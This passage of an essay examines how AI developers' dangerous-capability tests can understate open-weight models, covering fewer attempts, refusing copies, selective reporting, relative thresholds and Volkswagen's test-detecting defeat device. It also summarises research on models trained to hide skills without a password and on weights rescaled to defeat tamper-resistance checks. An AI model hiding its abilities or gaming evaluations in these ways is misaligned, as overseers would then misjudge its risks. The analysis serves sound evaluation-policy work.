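To miss only 26% of dangerous models, the developer needs R to be about 1.35. This assumes for simplicity that all the dangerous models are equally far over the threshold. Suppose the developer tells the regulator that it ran this test, but does less elicitation, which halves R. The test then misses about 51% of dangerous models, and 18% of the models that pass are dangerous, although the regulator believes the figure is 10%. If the developer makes no real effort, every model passes and 30% of the passing models are dangerous.

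A regulator that expected developers to run the useless test would learn nothing from a pass and would go back to refusing release. This would protect the public, but it would hurt an honest developer that paid for a strong test and cannot prove it ran one.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) offers some grounds for optimism. In its model, a sender runs experiments in private and chooses which outcomes to disclose, yet the receiver can still end up as well informed as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's version. To do so, the receiver has to allow for selective disclosure and respond to silence with the decision the sender likes least. Under a release rule, the regulator would refuse open release until the developer had produced convincing evidence. But a developer that conceals weak elicitation goes beyond selective disclosure by presenting a weak experiment as a strong one, and the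 regulator needs a way to tell the two apart.

Suspicion is even less of a check under a company's own policy, because the developer both reports the score and decides whether to accept it. A low score can then remove the extra conditions even if no one outside the company believes it.

### What could make a strong test worthwhile

Developers also have reasons to test properly. In the payoff model, the weak test gains the developer $14 million but lets a dangerous model through 30% of the time. To outweigh that gain, each dangerous model let through would have to cost the developer about $47 million on average.

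Developers compete to advertise high scores in programming and science, and many of the same skills are useful for hacking or laboratory work. A company that calls its model the best programmer in the world will find it awkward to report that the model can barely find a software flaw. Dranove and Jin describe how competition can lead firms to disclose their quality. The best firm does so to stand out, then the second best does the same, and so on until only the worst firm has a reason not to.

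Marketing gives developers a reason to test thoroughly for abilities that customers want. It gives them much less reason to test for dangerous ones, because customers have little reason to pay for proof that a model won't help someone attack a third party. A developer can also spend months on elicitation for the programming scores and an afternoon on the hacking ones. An experiment by van der Weij and colleagues showed that scores on dangerous and harmless abilities can be made to diverge. An unexplained gap should still make outsiders suspicious, so marketing probably helps expose crude under-elicitation more than it prevents careful under-elicitation.

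The staff who run the tests know how much time and computing power they had, and many of them took the job because they worry about the dangers they test for. They can refuse to approve a result, complain to the board or go public, which makes it harder for a manager to delete a run that crossed the threshold. They are less able to prevent a short deadline, because they cannot prove that another month would have changed the result. They also face the pressure that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes.

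**Liability.** If someone uses a published model to cause serious harm, victims may sue the developer. Polinsky and Shavell find that the effect on testing depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. In their model, firms take enough care to avoid paying, so a duty to disclose still discourages testing. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. A developer liable for the full $1 billion of harm in the earlier example would have an overwhelming reason to run the strong test.

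In practice, the developer would be unlikely to have to pay for all the damage. Victims would have to show that the model made a difference to an attack by someone who may have retrained it and may never be identified. The damage could also be greater than the company could pay. A strong test also adds legal risk, because it creates a record that the developer knew about the danger.

Raising the damages for concealment doesn't necessarily help. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), a seller who already has an estimate of an asset's value discloses it less often when the damages for withholding it rise, or when buyers become more likely to discover the concealment. The result does not carry over directly to a developer that avoids forming an estimate, but it is a reason not to assume that larger penalties always produce more honesty.

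One deterrent to weak testing is particular to open-weight models. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain and retest the model and show that the developer's score was too low. Rival companies have the equipment to do this and a commercial reason to publish what they find. A developer that expects to release more models has to consider whether regulators and customers will believe its next report.

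The threat of exposure may be too small to deter a developer from running a weak test. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, an outsider has a 50% chance of exposing it if it is, and exposure would cost the developer $30 million in lost trust. The expected cost is then only $4.5 million. The developer may also have a plausible excuse, because elicitation methods improve and a high score a year later may reflect better tools rather than a careless original test.

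By the time an outsider exposes a weak test, the release can't be undone, and the outsider's findings may show people who already have the weights what the model can be made to do.

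## How can a test understate what a model can do?

A developer testing a model makes a series of choices, from which copy to test to how to word the conclusion. At almost every step, the developer can lower the result without writing anything false. Most of these choices leave a sign in the published account, often an omission.

### Choosing which copy to test

The simplest way to get a low score is to test a version that refuses dangerous requests, since refusals usually count as failures. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) want developers to publish results for both the released version and a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse, so that readers can also see whether the safeguards work. If a developer publishes only one score, readers can look for the share of tasks the model refused.

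A label such as "low-refusal" is no substitute for a model's refusal rate. Bowen and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without defining the term. Meta described some hacking tests as run "without guardrails" although the models kept refusing. A low-refusal model might refuse one request in fifty or one in five. A model that refuses one in five cannot score above 80%, even if it is able to do every task.

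A test may also understate a model's abilities because it was run too early. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may test one before the final version exists. This gives them early warning, but a model's abilities can grow quickly late in training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made its open-weight model K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more training, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house hacking test, while one version with the extra training solved 90.5%.

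The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the newest frontier models, but that result was a poor guide to its successor three months later. Readers can compare the test date with the release date, and check whether the developer names the checkpoint it tested and says how much training followed.

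Even the final model, with its refusals removed, may have skills that prompts don't bring out. Researchers have trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task the best-hidden skills came back only with further training. So if a developer describes its prompts and tools but no training, readers learn little about what an attacker could do with the weights. If the developer did retrain the model, readers need to know what data it used, how long it trained, and whether the score was still rising at the end. Scores on ordinary tasks before and after retraining are also useful, because a badly run training job can make a model worse.

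### Tools, attempts and computing time

A model tested without a web browser or a way to run its own code will fail tasks that it might finish for an attacker who adds those tools. Sometimes the model has the right tool but the tool is broken, or a time limit cuts off every long answer. Testers can find these failures by reading transcripts of the model's attempts. A reader should be wary if the developer doesn't list the tools or say that anyone read the transcripts, especially if the model failed every attempt at a whole group of tasks.

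The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. Extra attempts help an attacker most in hacking, where it is usually obvious whether an exploit worked. They help less in biology, where a wrong protocol can look as good as a right one and checking it takes laboratory work. The developer should state how many attempts it allowed, and whether the score is an average over attempts or the share of tasks solved at least once.

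Giving two models the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is a fair way to compare their skill, but it understates what the cheaper model offers an attacker on a fixed budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test with equal token limits. On each of 70 short hacking tasks, AISI allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. In a longer test, a model attacked a simulated company network with a limit of 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, one run of the longer test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run.

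### Tasks and human baselines

A developer can choose tasks that miss what its model does well. V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated company network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was not at the frontier in hacking. A developer that wanted V4-Pro to look weak could report only the network test.

The mix of easy and hard tasks also affects the score. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. It will score 76% on a test with four easy tasks for every hard one, but 34% on a test with four hard tasks for every easy one. Readers should look for results broken down by skill and difficulty, and for an explanation if the developer has dropped a test it used on earlier models.

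Some thresholds compare the model with people, and the developer may be able to choose which people. A model could perform worse than a team of leading specialists and still help a novice a great deal, so a threshold about novices should be tested by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. AISI has found that models already outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments failed. A developer that reports a leading model as below expert level in biology should therefore say who the experts were and how much time they had.

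Some human baselines are estimates. AISI timed experts on over a third of its short hacking tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest, which it acknowledges could be too high or too low. If a developer doesn't say how it measured a human baseline, readers should treat that baseline as a guess.

### When to stop and what to write

A team can stop testing as soon as the score is safely low. It can also check its results unevenly, looking for leaked answers and software errors when a score is high but accepting a low score immediately. Even if each correction is justified, together they lower the score.

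Stopping a test early is reasonable when a model is far below the threshold, for example if it fails nearly all of a much easier version of the test. When the model is closer, the most useful evidence is a chart of score against effort. AISI plots a model's progress through its simulated network against tokens used, so readers can see whether the progress had levelled off. A single score from a single set-up, with no reason given for stopping, doesn't show whether another week of work would have changed the result.

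The developer's description of the result can also understate what the model can do. "The model does not consistently enable users to build a working exploit" could be true of a model that succeeds 30% of the time, yet five independent attempts with that model would produce at least one success 83% of the time. Words such as "meaningful" and "fully autonomous" are similarly unclear if the developer hasn't defined them before the test. A reader can check such a claim by asking what number would have made it false. Meta's one-sentence public account of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons tests on Llama 3.1, quoted by Bowen and colleagues, was that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Meta gave no scores and did not say whether the copy it tested refused requests.

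### An example with a 60% threshold

Suppose a policy sets its release threshold at 60% on a hacking test. A developer tests one model in five ways, each adding something to the one before.

| Test | Score | Position against the threshold | Gap to the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released version, which refuses some requests | 38% | 22 points below | 26 points |
| Helpful-only version | 49% | 11 points below | 15 points |
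| Tools added | 55% | 5 points below | 9 points |
| Training on hacking data added | 61% | 1 point above | 3 points |
| More attempts added | 64% | 4 points above | none |

No step adds more than 11 points. A developer that stopped after adding tools could truthfully write that it had removed the model's refusals, equipped it properly and measured a score below the threshold, but anyone willing to train the model could still get a score above it.

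A safety margin helps only if it is at least as large as the amount by which the test understates the model. A 10-point margin, which requires a score of 50% or less, would block the model on the 55% result but allow the helpful-only version at 49% and the refusing version at 38%, although those scores understate the model by more. Blocking the 38% result would take a margin of more than 22 points, which would also block a different model that scored 40% after the most thorough testing. Weaker tests need wider margins, so a fixed margin favours developers that test badly.

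### The part played by chance

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Suppose a model would solve 62% of all the questions a tester might ask, and the developer tests it on 50 fresh ones. It scores below 60% if it gets 29 or fewer right. The chance of that is

Σ C(50, i) × 0.62^i × 0.38^(50 − i), summed from i = 0 to 29, ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. If the developer runs three such tests, each with 50 new questions, the chance that at least one score is below 60% is

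1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70.

The developer gets a dangerous model under the threshold about 70% of the time by reporting only the lowest score, without weakening any individual test. If it pooled all 150 answers instead, the chance would be about 28%.

Larger tests are more reliable. With 500 questions, the model has about a 17% chance of scoring below 60%. Luck can also hurt an honest developer, because a model with a true rate of 58% would reach 60% on a 50-question test about 44% of the time. Readers should check whether the developer reports the number of questions, a margin of error and the number of runs, though they can't verify the number of runs.

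### Gaming a relative threshold

When the threshold is another model's score, as in DeepSeek's tiers, a developer can test the reference model more thoroughly than its own. The model in the 60% example would score 55% if tested with tools but no extra training, and would rank below a reference model that scored 58% under the most thorough test.

The developer may also be able to choose a stronger reference model. If the rule refers to "existing models" without specifying which, a developer can pick whichever model does best on its chosen test, or count one available only through a company's servers. It can take the reference model's score from a public leaderboard, where someone else has already worked hard to raise it. Signs of this are different tools or numbers of attempts for the two models, scores copied from elsewhere, and a reference model that changes between releases without explanation.

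Developers already choose test settings and sources of comparison scores when they advertise. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot, for the model's launch, ran its own model at maximum reasoning effort and took competitors' scores from a mixture of leaderboards, company documents and its own runs. A developer wants its model to come out ahead in an advertisement, but under a relative threshold it would want the model to come out behind, and could use the same choices to get that result.

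Moonshot applied its own relative standard to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but Maier notes that outsiders could not check this because the comparison used an in-house test.

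An outside test later gave the claim some support. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model, dates from June 2026, four months before K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's model seems to trail the closed frontier. K3.1 Pro is also the first open-weight model to reach that level. A relative rule can permit this because the level it allows rises as closed models improve.

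### How large elicitation gaps are

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a test can understate a model's capabilities. It surveyed techniques such as better prompting, tools and light further training, and expressed each improvement as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

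In later tests on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, modest changes to the software around the model raised the success rate from 40% to 92%. GPT-4 Turbo's gain on the buffer-overflow benchmark was even larger.

Those figures compare simple early set-ups with much better ones. Developers now train models to reason at length and use tools, so a basic set-up probably brings out more of a model's ability than it did in 2023. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models it compared in 2026, and thought its results were probably only slightly too low. But that estimate was for a competent test that lacked some fine-tuning and optimisation. If a model refuses the tasks, it could still score at the bottom of the scale when its ability is at the top. The size of the gap depends on what the weaker test left out, so a regulator could not add one standard correction to every developer's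 score.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the loss of an ability

A developer can also get a lower score by making the model less capable. Moonshot noticed that its model's hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Maier, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

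Moonshot then measured the effect by giving each model the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint, and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version. Both versions took the same test, so weaker testing is unlikely to explain the drop.

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model can still exploit most of the flaws. But even a small drop can matter under a relative threshold. Constantin reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored lower than that, but would have scored higher without the removal.

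Chance may account for some of the drop. The four published scores (33.3%, 81%, 85.7% and 90.5%) match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, so the test may have had as few as 21 tasks. If so, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks. If two models each had a true success rate of 86%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in Moonshot's favour about one time in four. The result is still plausible, since removing practice material should make a model worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

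The loss may also be temporary. An attacker with the weights can train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, and K3.1 Pro was built on K3, which already had some hacking ability. A retraining test measures how far and how quickly the score recovers. If it recovers quickly, an attacker could restore the ability too. Slow recovery is harder to interpret, because a different retraining method might have been faster.

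A model that contains no information about the right answer can still learn it in one training step. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using a model with one weight, a. The model answers a × x when the correct answer is x, and x is either 1 or −1. If a is 0, the model always answers 0 and contains no information about the right answer. Its error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then gets every question right.

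Rosati and colleagues also retrained two real language models on biology questions related to weapons. Developers had filtered dangerous biology out of one model's original training data but not out of its counterpart's. After 293 training updates, the filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%, so filtering seemed to offer some protection.

The researchers then multiplied one set of the filtered model's internal weights by 8 and divided a matching set by 8. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers but responds differently to training. After the same number of updates, it reached 69.3%. On new questions it rose from 45.3% to 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, so filtering may still have helped a little. These are averages of only three runs, with a spread of several points. Even so, a tester who had tried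 only the original weights would have overestimated the protection from filtering.

In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained a tiny language model on a task and then removed the ability. The model needed about 250 steps to relearn the task, whereas a copy that had never learned it needed about 75. Missing knowledge alone can't explain the slow recovery, since the untrained copy learned faster. In one run, a similar rescaling cut relearning from 280 steps to 25.

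Retraining can also mislead in the other direction, because enough training may teach a model something it never knew. This hardly matters for a release decision, since the attacker ends up with the ability either way, but it does matter for judging whether the removal made an attack more expensive. To judge that, a tester would have to retrain K3.1 Pro and the unfiltered version on the same hacking data, try several methods on each, and compare the cost of reaching the same score. Moonshot published only the filtered model, so outsiders can measure how far retraining raises its score but would need Moonshot's help to make that comparison.

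## How hard do developers test open models before release?

At least two developers, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, have reported retraining an open-weight model to bring out its most dangerous abilities before publishing it. Meta disclosed that it skipped this step for one of its models. Many other developers say little or nothing about how hard they tested, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they did this work without reporting it. None of this reporting shows a developer testing weakly on purpose to qualify for open release.

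### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment

Wallace and colleagues imitated a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. They trained away gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further in biology and hacking, using the same reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

The biology training combined public question sets with private data, including questions on practical know-how that OpenAI had developed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. It also included practice at searching the web, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially improves scores on biology tests. In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The team made extra training material for that skill, a step that a developer hoping for a low score could have skipped.

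The team compared the retrained model with o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it asks for | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, by multiple choice | 1 point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
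| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Reasons why an experiment went wrong | Below | Clearly above all three |

Retraining made the biggest difference on the Gryphon test, where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat human experts, who score about 20%. It was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols.

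The retrained gpt-oss led other open models most clearly on TroubleshootingBench. The test's questions come from 52 protocols that specialists had used in their own laboratories and that are not online, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The original gpt-oss was also ahead on this test, so retraining can't explain the whole lead.

OpenAI ran four more biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology. On average, the retrained versions scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

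Further training barely improved the model's hacking. The model practised on 264 competition puzzles, with a computer terminal, security tools and a web browser that blocked sites containing the answers. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On the five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, neither of which helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and training it on more puzzles did not fix those problems.

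The team also tried training the model on successful solutions from a stronger one, and letting it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points, and reporting these results gives readers some evidence that the score had levelled off. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts against a copy of some software on a private machine, but would risk discovery against a live system.

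A real attacker might still do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they used fairly basic tools. They also did not train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data. They had some reason to expect little gain from doing so, because o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same filtering, scored about the same. The size of the remaining elicitation gap is unknown, but it is probably much smaller than if OpenAI had tested only the version it released.

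### How much risk did gpt-oss add?

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the three rival open models, which makes gpt-oss seem to add more danger than it did. Suppose the retrained gpt-oss scores 50% on a test and the best rival scores 47% as downloaded. The release seems to add 3 points. But if the same retraining would have raised the rival to 52%, attackers could already do better without gpt-oss, and the release adds nothing on that test.

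This error is conservative. Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in set-up to favour their own model, so they could be more confident when a rival model still scored higher.

OpenAI found that a rival was at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests when it made a different comparison, between the released gpt-oss, without browsing, and the other open models as downloaded. This comparison is less cautious because it does not show which model would gain most from fine-tuning. If gpt-oss were unusually easy to fine-tune, its release could add more risk than the scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they did not measure.

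On biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3. This raised the score that gpt-oss had to stay under, but it was fair because refusals would have hidden some of o3's ability. On hacking, OpenAI used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

### Meta's test without retraining

Meta chose a less demanding test for its Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the company did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It planned to explore malicious fine-tuning in future tests.

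In other respects, Meta tried to get high scores. It tested a range of instructions for each subject and reported the best result. It gave the model ten 15-minute attempts at each hacking task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Meta says longer attempts would have made almost no difference. But the model had only two basic tools, and Meta acknowledges that better ones might have revealed more ability.

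Meta's Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a public hacking test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 11, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 10 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 7. On a private set of 12 tasks that required a complete exploit, the Code World Model solved one, and none of the others solved more than two. In biology and chemistry, the Code World Model also scored at or below the level of the other models. Meta concluded that the model was within the "moderate" risk level of its Frontier AI Framework and released the weights.

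Meta's assumption about the attacker is doubtful, because an unskilled attacker can download a version that someone more skilled has already retrained. Retraining the Code World Model is also relatively cheap, since its 32 billion parameters make it small by current standards. Tse and colleagues argue that mainly well-resourced attackers can misuse the very largest open models this way, because fine-tuning them is expensive and requires expertise, but this is much less reassuring for a small model.

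The assumption also seems inconsistent with Meta's newer safety policy from April 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes that policy's aim to model "competent, incentivized adversaries whose capabilities reflect the specific deployment context". A competent adversary with access to open weights would surely consider retraining the model.

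Even so, running the missing test might not have changed Meta's decision. OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss, and Meta compared its model with rival models that it hadn't retrained either. These are reasons to expect a small elicitation gap, but Meta could have measured it.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. The company itself tested what the model knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings.

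Four outside organisations also had early access. Thinking Machines assigned Scale AI to test for general misuse and Handshake AI to test conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Of the four, FAR.AI's work came closest to testing the misuse abilities that most release thresholds cover.

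The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities. It considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Those questions cover part of what OpenAI's scores left out. The company concluded from its testing that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

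Readers have less evidence to check this conclusion than they have for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards, but gives no scores for them. The card does report that Inkling scored 78.0% and 98.6% on two tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, but these scores measure safeguards that an attacker would train away. In its launch announcement, the company said it was still studying how customisation affects safety behaviour and dangerous capabilities.

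Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. Their survey covered language models released between January and October 2025, so it could not have included Inkling, which also has a reported test of this kind. Their claim could still be true if "frontier" excludes Inkling, which Thinking Machines says is not among the most capable models. But gpt-oss is no longer the only prominent open-weight model with such a test, though its public record is much more detailed than Inkling's model card.

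### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered version of its model. The other nine families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Several of the ten were small models unlikely to reach a high danger threshold, so some of the missing tests matter less than others. The researchers also caution that companies may have used techniques they did not report.

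Developers often reported even less testing for earlier models. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1. For Qwen-2.5, Alibaba had published only basic tests, run with the model's safeguards in place.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared eight companies' leading models with the elicitation standard in the EU's Code of Practice. It found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.AI's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described some methods for their closed models. Google DeepMind, for example, allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. OpenAI named several techniques for GPT-5 but did not always say which tests it used them in.

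Two of the five models without reported methods, Grok-4 and Qwen3-Max, were closed at the time, so their developers did not need low scores to justify releasing the weights. These companies probably had a reason other than an open-release threshold for not describing their elicitation, and the same could be true of some companies that did publish weights.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on how they assessed the risks of their current leading models, using evidence collected until 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.AI each received an F.

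Elicitation was only one of six factors behind those grades, which also covered outside testing and rewards for finding security flaws, so an F does not show that a company's capability scores were too low. Because the index relied on public documents and a company survey, a developer that tested privately and did not answer the survey could receive a worse grade than its work deserved, although Z.AI answered the survey and still received an F.

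A test is also hard to judge when the developer doesn't clearly describe the attacker it has in mind. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang examined the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Some were quite specific about the attacker. Magic, an AI coding company, described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million for computing. Others, including Cohere and Nvidia, did not say which attackers they were worried about in biology or hacking. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not disclosed this either. Without a description of the attacker, readers can't tell whether five attempts at a task or a hundred would be realistic.

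Z.AI has since helped write the framework that calls worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. This publicly commits the company to a higher standard than its documentation for GLM-4.5 or GLM-4.6 showed it meeting, but the framework alone does not establish that Z.AI now runs such tests. DeepSeek has also become more open about testing. It commissioned the Concordia AI evaluation, and its new policy promises test summaries.

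### Why developers might say so little

Casper and colleagues offer three explanations for the missing safeguards and tests: companies are not using them, companies use them without documenting them, or effective methods are still underdeveloped. The first explanation doesn't establish why a company would skip a test. It might do so to avoid a high score, to save money, because it lacks the necessary staff, or because nobody asked for the test.

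Cost explains some shallow testing, but not why a developer would do no retraining at all. Casper and colleagues note that an attack that removes a model's safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Retraining a very large model costs more, since Inkling needs at least eight of Nvidia's high-end B300 chips to run at full precision, but a company that can train such a model already has access to that kind of hardware. The expensive part is a serious attempt to raise the model's dangerous abilities, with specialist data and a budget like that of OpenAI's assumed attacker. A developer that can't afford this could still remove the model's refusals and report the result.

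Lack of skill explains weak testing better in biology than in machine learning. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI know how to train capable models, and the methods for removing refusals are public. Fewer companies employ people who can write realistic questions about laboratory work. OpenAI relied on biosecurity specialists for some of its material and recruited 12 experts with PhDs to set a human baseline for TroubleshootingBench. Google presumably had the skill, since it described demanding tests for its closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reported no tampering tests for the open Gemma 3. It may have judged Gemma 3 too weak to justify the effort, which would be reasonable, but it should explain that decision.

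Some developers test more than they publish. Meta gave no scores for its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, and the Inkling card gives none for the modified versions. Developers can have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how to make a model more dangerous would also help attackers. To limit that risk, OpenAI published its general method and results but withheld the retrained weights. Other developers could do the same, so the risk of helping attackers does not justify withholding every score.

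The most worrying explanation is that developers test weakly on purpose, but this only partly fits the evidence from before December 2026. A weak test helps a developer qualify for release only if it has a threshold to stay below. According to the AI Safety Index, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI had no published safety framework as of June 2026. They could release their models without claiming to have passed any particular test. They may have avoided testing for other reasons, such as bad publicity or government pressure, but their silence about elicitation is poor evidence that they were trying to get around a release rule.

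Moonshot's behaviour also counts against a purely strategic explanation. As Constantin reported, the company published high hacking scores for both the filtered and unfiltered versions of K3.1 Pro. A company determined to avoid evidence of danger would not have looked for those results or published them. But Moonshot gained some favourable publicity from the reduction, so its openness here does not show that it would report a result that stopped a release.

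Meta comes closest to the pattern that critics fear. It had a release threshold and wanted to publish its Code World Model. It knew about malicious fine-tuning and decided not to use it in testing. Yet it disclosed that decision, gave a reason and made several other choices that would tend to raise the score. Meta deliberately used a weaker test, but there is no evidence that it did so to get a lower score.

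The surveys and company reports discussed here contain none of the internal messages or unreported runs that could prove deliberate under-elicitation. They are unlikely to, because they rely mainly on what developers choose to disclose. The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that deliberate under-elicitation has not happened.

More developers are also gaining a motive to test weakly. DeepSeek published its release tiers only in December 2026, so its next open models will be among the first that can avoid extra conditions under its own published policy by scoring low on capability tests.

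## What happened when car makers ran the tests for emission and fuel limits?

Car makers have tested their own products against legal limits for decades. In the United States, a maker measures the exhaust of representative cars and sends the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which issues the certificate the maker needs to sell that model. European makers have also run most of their own tests, under the supervision of an approval authority. In both systems the maker usually gains from a low reading, as an AI developer does under a release threshold. Volkswagen got low readings by cheating, while Hyundai and Kia chose favourable results from many runs. Other makers exploited loose test rules in Europe, and some of them produced high readings when a change in the law made high readings useful.

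### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to asthma attacks and other respiratory illness. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not build an engine that met the limits and sold well enough, so they wrote software to cheat the official test, known in US law as a defeat device. In the test, a car runs on rollers, called a dynamometer, and follows a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected that pattern, it turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

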